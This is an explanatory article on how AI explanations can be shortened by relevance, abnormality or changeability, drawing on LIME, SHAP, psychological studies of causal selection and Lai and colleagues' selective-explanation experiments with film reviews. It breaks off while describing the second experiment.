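# Selecting AI explanations by relevance, abnormality or changeability for different users

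## What an AI explanation contains and why it has to be shortened

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to make the outputs of machine learning models understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. Much of its work concerns single predictions. A prediction is a model's output for one case, such as that a film review is positive, that a patient has flu, or that a lender should refuse an application. A model may use dozens or thousands of pieces of information to make a prediction, and few people want to read about all of them, so somebody has to decide which ones an explanation will mention. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed basing that decision on the person the explanation is for, and offered three goals for it: relevance, abnormality and changeability.

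### Features, attributions and counterfactuals

A feature is one piece of information a model uses about a case, such as a word in a review or an applicant's income. The most popular way to explain a prediction is to give each feature a number, called a feature attribution, that measures how much the feature pushed that one prediction up or down. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates this with a model that predicts flu. Sneezing and a headache count towards the diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor who sees these attributions can compare them with what she knows about the patient.

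LIME, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to a model's internals. To explain how a model classified a film review, it makes many copies of the review with words deleted at random, runs the model on each copy, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. It then fits a simple weighted sum of the words to the results. The weight on each word is that word's attribution, and the sum approximates the model only for texts similar to this review. LIME also caps the number of words in the sum. Ribeiro and colleagues used a constant cap but suggested that it could be as high as the user can handle.

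SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It starts from a base value, the average prediction the model would make if it knew nothing about the case. It then reveals the features one at a time and records how far each one moves the expected prediction. The order can matter. If a model adds a penalty only when two rare features occur together, whichever feature comes second collects most of the penalty. SHAP therefore averages over all possible orders, and the results add up exactly to the prediction:

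prediction = base value + sum of the feature attributions

Lundberg and Lee showed that only one set of attributions has this property, gives zero to missing features, and never lowers a feature's attribution when the model changes to depend on it more. Exact calculation takes a lot of computation because the number of feature combinations doubles with every feature added (twenty features give about a million), so SHAP usually relies on approximations. The calculation is short for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the features vary independently, each attribution is the weight times the difference between the feature's value in this case and its average value.

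A counterfactual explanation instead states what would have had to differ for the model to decide otherwise. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have offered the loan at £45,000. Their definition holds every other variable constant, and their ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. Such an explanation is already short because it names only the features that would have to differ and leaves out the model's internal workings. But the explainer must still choose among counterfactuals, because one refusal can have several true ones, such as one about income and another about debt. Wachter and colleagues point out that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one to report.

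### Faithfulness and over-reliance

A tidy explanation can still be inaccurate about what drove the model's prediction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes this accuracy, called faithfulness, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. For example, a text generator trained on explanations written by humans may produce persuasive sentences, but nothing in its training makes them reflect the computation behind the decision.

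For a small linear model, anyone can check an explanation's faithfulness by arithmetic. This is much harder for large neural networks, because nobody can observe their reasoning directly and researchers have to use indirect tests based on different assumptions. The results can vary by task and model, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats faithfulness as an open validation problem. Shortening an explanation can also limit its faithfulness, since, as Ribeiro and colleagues concede, an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model.

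Over-reliance means accepting a model's prediction when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. The opposite error, under-reliance, is rejecting a correct prediction.

Explanations have a poor record of protecting people from over-reliance, though one might expect them to help by exposing bad reasoning. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that explanations alone do not reduce over-reliance, and Lai and colleagues cite several experiments in which explanations made it worse. A possible reason, according to research described in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), is that people weigh the effort of checking against the ease of agreeing. Explanations then help only if they make checking easier or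 more worthwhile than trusting, which a long list of weights is unlikely to do.

### Why a full list of reasons fails readers

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can be expected to understand why the model made it, even if they can inspect every weight. Models with far fewer features can also be hard to understand. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. In the main comparison, everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price, and only the presentation of the model differed. Participants saw a model that used either two or all eight of the facts, and they saw either the model's weights or only its output.

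The model priced two apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms much too high. Participants who could see the weights corrected these prices less than participants who could not. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had kept people from noticing the odd layouts. In a later experiment, they showed some participants a note saying the apartments were unusual, and the difference essentially disappeared. When they reanalyzed their first two experiments, they also found that people who saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's output, staying close to its predictions and estimating the price. This analysis was not planned in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment with the note, but both fit the idea that even eight weights were too many to take in.

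People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at guessing its output, but they followed it no more closely in the cases where doing so would have improved their estimates. The explanation they saw left nothing out, because the model used only two features. Showing two reasons from a model that used eight is riskier because it omits the other six.

Studies of other kinds of explanation also suggest keeping them short. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports an earlier study of explanations made up of concepts, in which the largest share of participants preferred fewer than 16 concepts and accuracy was highest with at most eight. In a meeting-scheduling experiment, *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) compared explanations that cited two people's preferences with longer ones. Participants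 tended to prefer the shorter version, much more strongly when the longer one cited four preferences than when it cited three. However, a preference for short explanations is weaker evidence than better decisions made with them. For tabular data, such as lenders' records, *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) still calls for formal tests of how the size of explanations built from typical examples affects people's performance.

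The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the notices that lenders send to refused applicants, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the principal reasons for a refusal but sets no fixed number. It advises that more than four reasons are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". The bureau amended the underlying regulation in April 2026, but none of the three principal changes that Financial Services Perspectives (2026) lists concerns the number of reasons.

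A limit on an explanation's length does not determine which reasons to include. People face the same problem when they explain things to each other, and the psychologist Bertram Malle has a useful account of how they deal with it. *How the Mind Explains Behavior* (Malle, 2006) treats an explanation as both a cognitive and a social act. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of social science for AI researchers, describes the two kinds of process in Malle's account. Information processes gather and assemble the reasons, and impression management processes govern how the explainer communicates them.

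*Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) uses an everyday example to show that the same reason can be worded in two ways. Asked why a friend went to a certain café, a speaker can answer that it has the best cappuccino, or that the friend *thinks* it has. The speaker needs no new information to give the second answer, but adding "thinks" can convey an attitude towards the friend.

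Lai and colleagues apply the division to AI. They argue that methods such as LIME and SHAP gather reasons but largely neglect communicating them. Miller reports that people typically pick one or two causes out of many when they explain something. To do the same, an AI system needs a purpose to guide its choice, which Lai and colleagues call a selectivity goal. They took three goals from psychological research on how people choose which causes to mention, and designed a system that learns a recipient's preferences from a small sample of human judgments. Relevance prioritizes reasons the recipient would think bear on the task, abnormality prioritizes those the recipient would find surprising or out of place, and changeability prioritizes those a person can change, starting with the easiest. With any of these goals, the display may hide the remaining reasons or show them more faintly.

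### A refused loan application

To illustrate the three goals, suppose a lender uses a linear model with six features to score loan applications. The score is the log-odds of refusal, or the natural logarithm of the chance of refusal divided by the chance of acceptance. A score of zero means even chances, and the lender refuses any application that scores above zero. The average applicant scores −1.0, which corresponds to a 27% chance of refusal.

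Each contribution in the table is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average, which is the rule for linear models when features are treated as independent. This applicant's debt-to-income ratio, the share of income that goes on debt payments, is 10 percentage points above the average, which adds 0.70 to the score at 0.07 per point. Income has a negative weight, so earning $12,000 less than the average adds another 0.60. Only the clean record on late payments counts in the applicant's favour. The method resembles one that the CFPB accepts for choosing which reasons to disclose, in which the lender finds the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for all applicants.

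A credit enquiry is a lender's check on someone's credit record, and only 2 in 100 applicants have five or more. The browser feature is 1 if the applicant used an outdated web browser and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.1 because 1 in 10 applicants use an outdated browser. The six contributions add up to 2.45, which raises the score from −1.0 to 1.45, equivalent to an 81% chance of refusal.

| Feature | Applicant's value | Average value | Weight | Contribution to refusal score |
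|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 45% | 35% | +0.07 per percentage point | +0.70 |
| Income | $38,000 | $50,000 | −0.05 per $1,000 | +0.60 |
| Credit enquiries | 5 | 1 | +0.15 per enquiry | +0.60 |
| Outdated browser | 1 | 0.1 | +0.50 | +0.45 |
| Years of credit history | 4 | 9 | −0.08 per year | +0.40 |
| Late payments | 0 | 1 | +0.30 per late payment | −0.30 |
| Average applicant's score | | | | −1.00 |
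| **Applicant's total score** | | | | **1.45** |

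## How people choose which causes to mention

Almost any event has more causes than anyone would list when asked about it. In 1958, the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson illustrated this with a fatal road accident, an example that *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) takes up. A physician might attribute the death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defect in the brakes, and a civic planner to the tall shrubbery at the turning. All four can be right. Philosophers and psychologists call the choice of one or two causes from such a set "causal selection".

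Even a simple event has many causes. Miller describes a diagram by the psychologist Denis Hilton of a story, only a few paragraphs long, in which a Mr Jones dies in a car crash. The diagram contains over 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the accident.

People choose which causes to mention in similar ways, and psychologists have found several regularities in these choices. Some philosophers have thought that a theory of causation should leave such choices out. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2018) quotes John Stuart Mill, who held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and David Lewis, who called singling one out "invidious discrimination".

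Which cause people mention depends partly on what the questioner is comparing the event with. Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, argues that every why-question contains an unspoken "rather than". The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after a launch in cold weather, which had stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets. The cold and the seals are both part of the same causal story, but the cold is a good answer if someone asks why the shuttle exploded on this launch rather than on earlier ones, and the faulty seals are a better answer if the question is about its design.

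### Abnormal conditions

People often explain an event without stating what they are comparing it with, and they then seem to compare it with what normally happens. The legal theorists Hart and Honoré proposed this account, and Hilton illustrates it with a train crash. The train would not have crashed if it had been slower or lighter, or if a rail had not been bent. But if trains usually run at that speed with that load, people name the bent rail as the cause and treat the speed and weight as background.

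Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, turned the idea into a psychological model and reported two experiments on it. Participants read about events, such as Ralph tripping over Linda while dancing or Sally buying something at a supermarket, along with facts about how often similar things happened. For both of these events, the facts were that almost everyone else does the same, that it happens with almost every other partner or shop, and that it has almost always happened before. Participants attributed the tripping to something special about Ralph and something special about Linda. For the purchase, they chose the answer that there was nothing special about Sally, the supermarket or the occasion.

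The difference probably arose because participants already knew that most people buy something when they visit a supermarket, but only some people trip over their dance partners. However, participants chose from answers as broad as "something special about Ralph", and Hilton concedes that an attribution this vague can be true but useless. The experiment shows that people bring norms to the task, but it provides less evidence about how they choose between specific causes.

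In a later study by Hilton, participants read that a hammer hit a watch and the watch broke, which makes the hammer the obvious explanation. They then learned that the blow was part of a routine test in a factory. They rated the hammer as a less informative, less relevant and worse explanation, but were just as convinced that the blow broke the watch. In another story, a factory worker blamed his workplace for his lung cancer, and participants then learned that he smoked heavily and that the disease ran in his family. Here they also became less convinced that the explanation was true. People can therefore stop mentioning a cause they still believe in, which is different from changing their diagnosis, as they did in the cancer story.

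What counts as abnormal also depends on what the listener knows. In an experiment reported in *Attribution in Conversational Context*, speakers explained the same event differently depending on what they believed the person asking knew about it. People who pay close attention to how they come across to others were no more likely than anyone else to adjust their explanations this way.

Whether an event seems abnormal depends on more than how rare it is. Miller describes a study in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people one of two versions of a story about Mr Jones, who was in a car crash on his way home. In one version he took an unusual route, and in the other he took his usual route but left work early. Asked to imagine themselves as his relatives and complete a sentence beginning "if only", people tended to undo the unusual route or the early departure, depending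 on which version they had read, rather than simply picking the least probable event in the story. When people were asked to take the side of the other driver's family instead, they more often undid something that driver had done.

In a rival, statistical account, Cheng and Novick (1991) argue that people distinguish causes from background conditions by covariation, meaning how much more often the effect occurs when the candidate cause is present than when it is absent, across the set of events that the context suggests. Oxygen is present in nearly every room whether or not there is a fire, so it does not covary with fires and people treat it as a background condition. The two accounts agree here, because something that is always present is also normal. They differ when a norm concerns what people should do rather than how often they do it, as in the missing-pens experiment described below.

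### Controllable and intentional actions

People also favour causes that somebody could have controlled. In a 1991 study that Miller describes, Girotto and colleagues wrote a story about a Mr Bianchi, who gets home late from work and finds his wife unconscious. She later dies. Of the four events that delayed him, he controlled only his decision to stop at a bar for a drink. The others were outside his control, such as abnormal traffic. Asked which event they would undo, participants overwhelmingly chose the bar, regardless of where the stop came in the sequence or whether the story presented it as normal. In a further experiment, participants were more likely to undo a stop he chose freely, such as going to the bar, than one forced on him by circumstances, such as an asthma attack.

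This is indirect evidence about explanations, because mentally undoing an event is different from explaining an outcome. But Hilton cites research by Wells and Gavanski, who found that the conditions people are most likely to mentally undo are also those they are most likely to judge to be causes.

Hilton, McClure and colleagues asked participants to rate explanations for events, including an accident caused by ice on a road. Depending on the version of the story, someone had sprayed the road deliberately, someone had put water on it unintentionally, or the water had come from a storm. Participants rated the deliberate act as the best explanation and the storm as the worst. The researchers argue that people choose an intentional act over a more recent abnormal cause if they find that the act led to it. If a man dies after eating poisoned food, the poison explains his death until it emerges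 that someone put it there to kill him. Alicke, Mandel and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Conceptions in Social Explanation and Moral Evaluation*, suggest that people see a voluntary act as self-willed, so they feel no need to trace its causes further.

This preference has exceptions. People usually say that Fred went to a restaurant because he was hungry, not because he had money in his pocket. But McClure and Hilton found that a missing precondition becomes more important when an action fails. If Fred wanted a coffee but could not afford one, his lack of money is a large part of the explanation. Norms also affect which controllable actions people choose. When McCloy and Byrne described a husband who made several optional stops and got home late, participants were more likely to name a stop as a cause if they thought it was inappropriate, such as stopping for a burger.

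People also tend to name actions as causes more often than failures to act. *MoCa* (2023), which compares people's causal judgments with those of language models, lists several studies in which people named the person who acted as the cause rather than the person who failed to act.

Most of this research comes from rich Western countries. Alicke and colleagues report that East Asians tend to explain behaviour by circumstances more than Americans do, so the preference for citing people's choices may be weaker elsewhere.

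### Necessity, sufficiency and robustness

Other proposals concern how the outcome depends on a cause, regardless of how normal the cause was or who controlled it. A necessary cause is one without which the outcome would not have happened. A sufficient cause produces the outcome without any other cause. A robust cause would still have produced the outcome if the surrounding conditions had been somewhat different.

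Miller uses an example about beetles to distinguish necessity from sufficiency. Suppose either of two mutations gives a beetle long wings, but only at certain temperatures. Temperature then explains long wings better than either mutation does, because long wings require the right temperature but can occur with either mutation. Now suppose a third mutation produces long wings at any temperature. According to the philosopher James Woodward, people would prefer to cite that mutation over a combination of temperature and one of the others, because it is enough by itself.

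Chockler and Halpern turned necessity into a matter of degree, which they call responsibility:

responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

Here N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause. If a beetle has both of the original mutations, removing one makes no difference until the other is gone, so N is 1 and each mutation has a responsibility of 1/2. The outcome already depends on the temperature, so the temperature has a responsibility of 1. Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested the formula with a game in which each player counted the triangles in an image and teams won or lost based on their players' combined accuracy. The formula was better at predicting how much responsibility participants assigned to each player than two simpler models, including one based only on how far off the player's count was.

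In experiments published in 2010, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo found that people judge causes differently depending on how they understand an event. Participants judged causal claims about human actions, which were either intentional or accidental, and about biological traits, which either served a function or arose incidentally. When participants understood an event in terms of its purpose, they cared whether the outcome would have happened without the cause, but not whether a physical process connected the two. They cared about both when they understood the event in terms of its mechanism.

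Lombrozo also argues that good causes to cite are "portable", meaning that what someone learns about them applies in other situations. Robustness is therefore useful in practice, because a cause that works only in one unusual set of circumstances is little help in predicting what will happen next time.

### Ranking causes by normality

Halpern and Hitchcock formalize the preference for abnormal causes. They begin with a causal model, a set of variables and equations for how each one depends on the others. In their simplest example, a fire starts only if someone lights a match and oxygen is present. The match and the oxygen play the same role in the equation, since removing either prevents the fire. To tell them apart, Halpern and Hitchcock add an ordering of possible worlds from more to less normal, where a world is one complete assignment of values to the variables.

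To show that something was a cause, one has to find a world in which it was different and the outcome did not happen. Halpern and Hitchcock call this world a witness. (It may also change other variables, which matters when two causes would each have been enough.) They add two rules:

- A witness counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened.
- One cause ranks above another if its most normal witness is more normal than the other's.

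When a lit match starts a fire, the match counts as a cause but the oxygen in the room does not. The witness for the match, meaning the alternative world in which it is missing and no fire starts, is an ordinary room with oxygen and no lit match. For the oxygen, the witness is a world in which someone lights a match in a room without oxygen, which is much stranger than the actual fire. In a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, the ordering of worlds by normality changes, and the oxygen can also count as a cause.

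An action can be abnormal because it breaks a rule, even if it is common. In an experiment by Knobe and Fraser, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Both groups usually take them anyway. Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Participants rated their agreement with one of two statements on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was 2.2 for the statement that the professor had caused the problem and −1.2 for the statement that the assistant had. Both actions were necessary for the problem and both were common, so the rule against professors taking pens probably explains the gap.

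Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7 and found a smaller difference, with the professor rated 4.05 and the assistant 2.51. In a version where professors were also allowed to take pens, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, even though the assistant did the same thing in both versions. This suggests that people judge causes partly by comparing them with each other, as we would expect if people rank causes.

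Rankings can also show why only some failures to act count as causes. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) considers a sick patient, Billy, who goes untreated. Any of a hundred doctors could have treated him, but only one had the job of doing so. A world in which that doctor treats Billy is more normal than what happened, while a world in which another doctor steps in is less normal. So only the responsible doctor's failure is a cause of Billy's continued illness.

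The weakness of this approach is that it doesn't supply the ordering. Halpern and Hitchcock deliberately leave open whether the ordering should reflect statistics, morality, law, company policy or the proper working of a machine. They show that four incompatible views about whether a neighbour's failure to water some flowers caused them to die each correspond to a different ordering. The framework is therefore good for locating a disagreement, but it predicts what people will say only if someone can establish the ordering without first looking at their answers.

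### Explanations that improve a decision

Harding and colleagues try to explain why people have these preferences. They treat an explanation as an act of communication, which is good to the extent that it helps the listener make a better decision.

The listener knows that something happened but is unsure which causal situation produced it. When the speaker says "because X", the listener rules out every situation in which X was not a cause, keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged, and chooses an action. The speaker knows the true situation and picks the explanation that should lead the listener to the best action. The value of the explanation is the listener's expected payoff after hearing it minus his expected payoff without it.

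Hanson's witnesses fit this pattern. The barrister is addressing a jury that must decide whether to convict the driver, and the carriage-builder is addressing engineers who will design the next model. The listener's needs matter more than the speaker's profession. If the physician had seen the crash and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, describing the victim's internal injuries would not help the court.

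#### The thatched roof

In an example from Harding and colleagues, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob lives nearby, also has a thatched roof, and wonders whether to replace it. He knows about the thatch and the drought but not which of them causes fires. He considers four possibilities equally likely, and the table gives his payoffs for each.

| Bob's choice | Thatch alone causes fires | Drought alone causes fires | Fires need both | Either is enough |
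|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the roof | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the roof | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Fires need both a thatched roof and a drought, so Bob should replace the roof. His friend Alice knows this but can mention only one cause. If she says "because the roof was thatched", he rules out the second column, and if she says "because there was a drought", he rules out the first. Each answer rules out one of four equally likely possibilities, so the two answers are equally informative.

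They are not equally useful. The model assumes that Bob tends to choose the better action but may not always do so:

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × expected payoff)

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably he chooses well. At zero he chooses at random, and as it grows he comes closer to always taking the action with the highest expected payoff. Suppose that β is 1:

- **After "because the roof was thatched"**, keeping the roof has a payoff of −1 in all three remaining cases. Bob replaces it with probability 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 0.73.
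- **After "because there was a drought"**, keeping the roof has an expected payoff of (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3. Bob replaces it with probability 1/(1 + e^−1/3), or about 0.58.

If Alice says nothing, the expected payoff of keeping the roof is −1/2 and the probability is about 0.62. Mentioning the drought is therefore slightly worse than saying nothing, even though the drought was real. Mentioning it rules out a possibility in which the thatch was dangerous and keeps the only one in which the thatch was harmless.

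With these payoffs, Alice's answer affects what Bob does only if he is an imperfect chooser. Keeping the roof has a negative expected payoff after either answer, so a perfect maximiser who takes Alice's words at face value would replace it both times, as he would have done without asking. Harding and colleagues, however, assume perfect maximisers in most of their examples. If keeping the roof were worth 3 instead of 1 when drought alone causes fires, its expected payoff after the drought answer would be +1/3, and a perfect maximiser would wrongly keep it. He would still replace it after the thatch answer.

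#### What the listener reads into the answer

Listeners can also learn from what a speaker leaves out. In another of the paper's examples, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross with him. Bob knows that his lateness is one reason, but he wonders whether Charlie is also upset that he forgot Charlie's birthday. When he asks Alice, she says, "because you were late". This helps Bob even though he already knew it, because Alice would have mentioned the birthday if it had mattered. He can therefore apologise for the lateness alone.

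Harding and colleagues also let the speaker subtract a penalty for the effort of producing and understanding a message. A longer explanation is then worth giving only if the additional causes improve the listener's decision enough to outweigh the extra effort. If two roommates have been drinking Bob's milk and he wants to confront the culprits, Alice should normally name both. But if Bob only needs to know whether thatch is dangerous, adding the drought to the explanation doesn't help him.

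#### The manipulation game

Speakers often do not know what decision the listener faces. For these cases, Harding and colleagues use a general substitute, which they call a manipulation game. The listener chooses one factor to change. The listener's score is the probability that changing that factor would change the outcome, calculated by weighting each possible circumstance by how likely it is.

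Suppose thatched roofs are rare (probability 0.1) and droughts are common (probability 0.9). If a fire needs both, changing the roof makes a difference only when there is a drought, which is 90% of the time, while changing the drought makes a difference only when the roof is thatched, which is 10% of the time. If either factor is enough by itself, changing one makes a difference only when the other is absent, so the figures become 10% for the roof and 90% for the drought.

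| Factor the listener changes | Fires need both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Thatched roof (rare) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Drought (common) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A listener who does not know how the causes combine does best by changing the one the speaker names. If the listener starts with the same four possibilities as before, the named cause has an expected score of 2/3 and the other has 1/3. The speaker should therefore name the rare cause when the outcome needs both and the common one when either is enough. Unlike the roof example, this works for a perfect maximiser.

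Several groups of psychologists have found that people prefer to cite abnormal causes when an outcome needs all of its causes, and normal ones when any of them would have been enough. Kirfel and colleagues found that listeners who know which cause is normal can also infer from an explanation whether the outcome needed both of its causes or only one.

### Whether usefulness covers the other criteria

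There is a good case that abnormality, controllability and the various kinds of dependence are all ways of being useful. The best evidence is the reversal in the manipulation game. If people simply liked abnormal causes, they would cite them however the causes combined. The usefulness account needs no separate rule about normality to predict when the preference should reverse. It also gives a reason to prefer robust causes, which let the listener change the outcome in more circumstances. Intentional actions fit the account if the listener is deciding whom to blame or what behaviour to correct. Hitchcock and Knobe have similarly argued that people single out causes largely to identify where to intervene.

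The covariation account also fits. Harding and colleagues point out that when every factor is either present or absent, the score in the manipulation game is a causal version of a standard measure of covariation. In that case, choosing a cause by Cheng and Novick's statistics gives the same result as choosing it by the listener's practical interests.

The pen example gives one reason to keep the criteria separate. Assistants and professors both usually took pens, so a manipulation game based on those frequencies would score the two about equally, but participants favored the professor. A defender of the usefulness account can reply that the real decision is whom to reprimand, which makes the professor the better answer. A similar reply works for Mr Bianchi. The manipulation game lets the listener change the traffic as easily as the stop at the bar, so it cannot by itself explain why people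 focused on the bar. It can if the listener is limited to actions that a person could actually take.

Each reply is reasonable, but each chooses the decision after seeing the result. Critics made a similar complaint about the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's earlier theory that the relevance of an explanation depends on context, objecting that with a suitable notion of relevance, anything could explain anything. Harding and colleagues avoid the most serious form of this problem because they allow only real causes, so nobody can cite the shrubbery if it played no part in the crash. But it is still easy to invent a decision that would favour almost any real cause. The account makes firm predictions only when the decision is known in advance, as it is for Bob's roof.

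Some of the evidence is also hard to explain as an effort to help a listener. Alicke and colleagues review studies in which people judged someone to be more of a cause of harm if they disliked the person, even when the reason for the dislike had nothing to do with the harm. This looks more like a bias towards blame. Harding and colleagues ran no new experiments. They show that their model reproduces the direction of known effects in constructed examples, and they say they are not offering a full defence of it.

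Usefulness is therefore more convincing as a reason for having the criteria than as a replacement for them. Someone who knows what the listener has to decide can work out which cause will help most, but otherwise has to rely on rules of thumb such as abnormality and controllability, which can conflict. On Mr Bianchi's journey, the traffic was abnormal and the stop at the bar was controllable. A traffic engineer would want to hear about the traffic, while a commuter trying to get home sooner would find the advice to skip the drink more useful.

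## How a system can choose which reasons to show

Alice could give Bob useful advice about his thatched roof because she knew what he had to decide. An AI system usually knows much less about its reader, so its designers have to supply that knowledge. Lai and colleagues collect a few judgments from people and train a small model to extend them to new cases. A later method gives a language model instructions, taken from theories of how people explain things, for choosing which of a prediction's feature attributions to show. Both methods work on attributions that a tool such as LIME has already calculated, and neither changes the model that made the prediction.

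### Learning from a few judgments

The first method has two steps. In the input step, people look at a small sample of cases and pick the features that fit the selectivity goal. In the selection step, a belief prediction model uses their answers to predict which features the recipient would pick in a new case, and the display prioritizes those features. Lai and colleagues built one version that uses the relevance goal to help people judge whether film reviews are positive or negative.

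The predictions came from BERT, a language model that is small by current standards. The researchers trained it for this task on only 200 reviews so that it would make enough mistakes for people to catch. It classified 85.2% of the test reviews correctly, while the best models at the time reached almost 95%. LIME scored the words in each review, and the ten highest-scoring words formed the original explanation. Words that counted towards a positive classification appeared in blue and those that counted towards a negative one in red, with darker shades for higher scores.

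A selection procedure called SP-LIME chose ten reviews as the sample for the input step. It picked reviews whose important words also occur in many other reviews, and avoided picking several that cover the same words. Judgments on these ten therefore apply to as many new reviews as possible.

The researchers collected judgments in two ways. With open-ended input, people read each review and wrote down the words they considered important for judging it. With critique-based input, they saw the words LIME had highlighted and marked whether they agreed that each one was important. Open-ended input lets people name words the AI overlooked, but it takes more effort. People named an average of 11.1 different words this way, while those who critiqued the AI's explanations approved an average of 51.9. The ten words named most often with open-ended input included no negative ones, whereas the critiques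 produced "annoying", "waste" and "worst" as well as words of praise.

#### The belief prediction model

A new review will contain many words that nobody has judged, so the system has to generalize. It represents each word by an embedding, a list of 100 numbers calculated from the contexts in which the word usually appears. Words with similar uses have similar numbers, so a person who marks "excellent" as relevant also makes the system more likely to treat "superb" as relevant. The belief prediction model is a logistic regression, which turns these numbers into a probability:

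probability that a word is relevant = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀))

Here x₁ to x₁₀₀ are the numbers in the word's embedding, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Lai and colleagues chose this simple model because each person supplied only about 100 labels, too few to train a complicated one.

The model also needs examples of irrelevant words. For these, the researchers drew words at random from those that the person had not selected, in the same number as the selected words. Some of these random words must have been relevant, but most words in a review give little indication of whether the critic liked the film. The researchers ignored the words that people rejected in their critiques because they found these rejections unreliable. People tended to reject words that pointed against the review's overall verdict, even if the colour showed the direction correctly. Someone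 reading a glowing review might reject "boring", for instance, although the word clearly bears on sentiment.

When the participant moves on to new reviews, the system greys out any highlighted word that the belief prediction model classifies as irrelevant. It never highlights a word outside LIME's original ten, so it cannot add a reason to the original explanation.

A weakness of this design is that the belief prediction model makes the same prediction for a word wherever it appears. The words it most often greyed out for people who had given critiques include "this", "is" and "movie", which seems right, but also "no", "not" and "bad". In a phrase such as "not bad", neither word means much without the other. *CafGa* (2025) describes a tool that could help, because it lets users choose how finely to divide a text before it calculates attributions. Participants rated the explanations people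 had made with the tool as the most helpful in 64% of comparisons.

A simpler method would work for the refused loan application, because every applicant has the same six features and a loan officer could rank them directly. Lai and colleagues expect direct ranking to become unmanageable for tables with many columns. A single judgement on each feature would also be too crude for selecting by abnormality, since one credit enquiry is ordinary and five are unusual.

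### Whose judgments to use

The recipient is the obvious person to ask which reasons to show. For changeability, the recipient may be the only suitable person, because applicants can differ greatly in what they can change. But not everyone has time to judge examples. Lai and colleagues also worry about inequality, since people with more time or expertise could give better input and get better explanations.

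A panel of people similar to the recipients can judge once, for everybody, which reasons are relevant. This assumes that people broadly agree, which is more plausible for the sentiment of film reviews than for personal finances. The method also gives power to whoever picks the panel. A lender that wanted to hide its outdated-browser feature could pick panel members who would call it irrelevant. Lai and colleagues acknowledge the danger of intentional misrepresentation but leave open how to regulate it.

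A third option is to ask experts, when recipients know too little to say what is relevant or abnormal. For example, few patients could say which blood test values bear on a diagnosis. However, experts' judgments suit some goals better than others. Doctors can tell a patient which results matter medically, but a result that would surprise the patient may be routine to the doctor.

### Two experiments with film reviews

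Lai and colleagues tested their system in two experiments. The first had 118 participants in three groups of about 40. One group gave open-ended judgments on the ten sample reviews, and another critiqued the AI's explanations of them. The control group gave no judgments and saw the original explanations throughout. Everyone then classified the same 20 new reviews while seeing the AI's prediction and explanation for each. The researchers had chosen the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

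The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, agreement with the AI, or over-reliance, although the open-ended group tended to do worst on accuracy and over-reliance. Participants who had given judgments found the task more mentally demanding than the control group did, probably because of the extra work. They also rated the AI as more useful and felt they understood it better, although the difference in understanding was borderline for the open-ended group.

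Two features of the experiment may have hidden a benefit. Mistakes were concentrated on two of the 20 reviews, so the results depended heavily on a few texts. The open-ended group had also given poor input. For example, when the AI misclassified a review that praised a performance by the singer Deanna Durbin, the system still highlighted words such as "this" and "to" as signs of a negative review for a participant who had given open-ended input, but greyed them out for one who had given critiques.

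The 161 participants in the second experiment gave no judgments of their own. The researchers trained a single belief prediction model on the majority vote of the first experiment's critique group, so everyone who saw selective explanations saw the same ones. Two of the four groups classified the original 20 reviews, and the other two classified randomly drawn reviews, again with half of the AI's predictions wrong. In each pair, one group saw the original explanations and the other saw selective ones.

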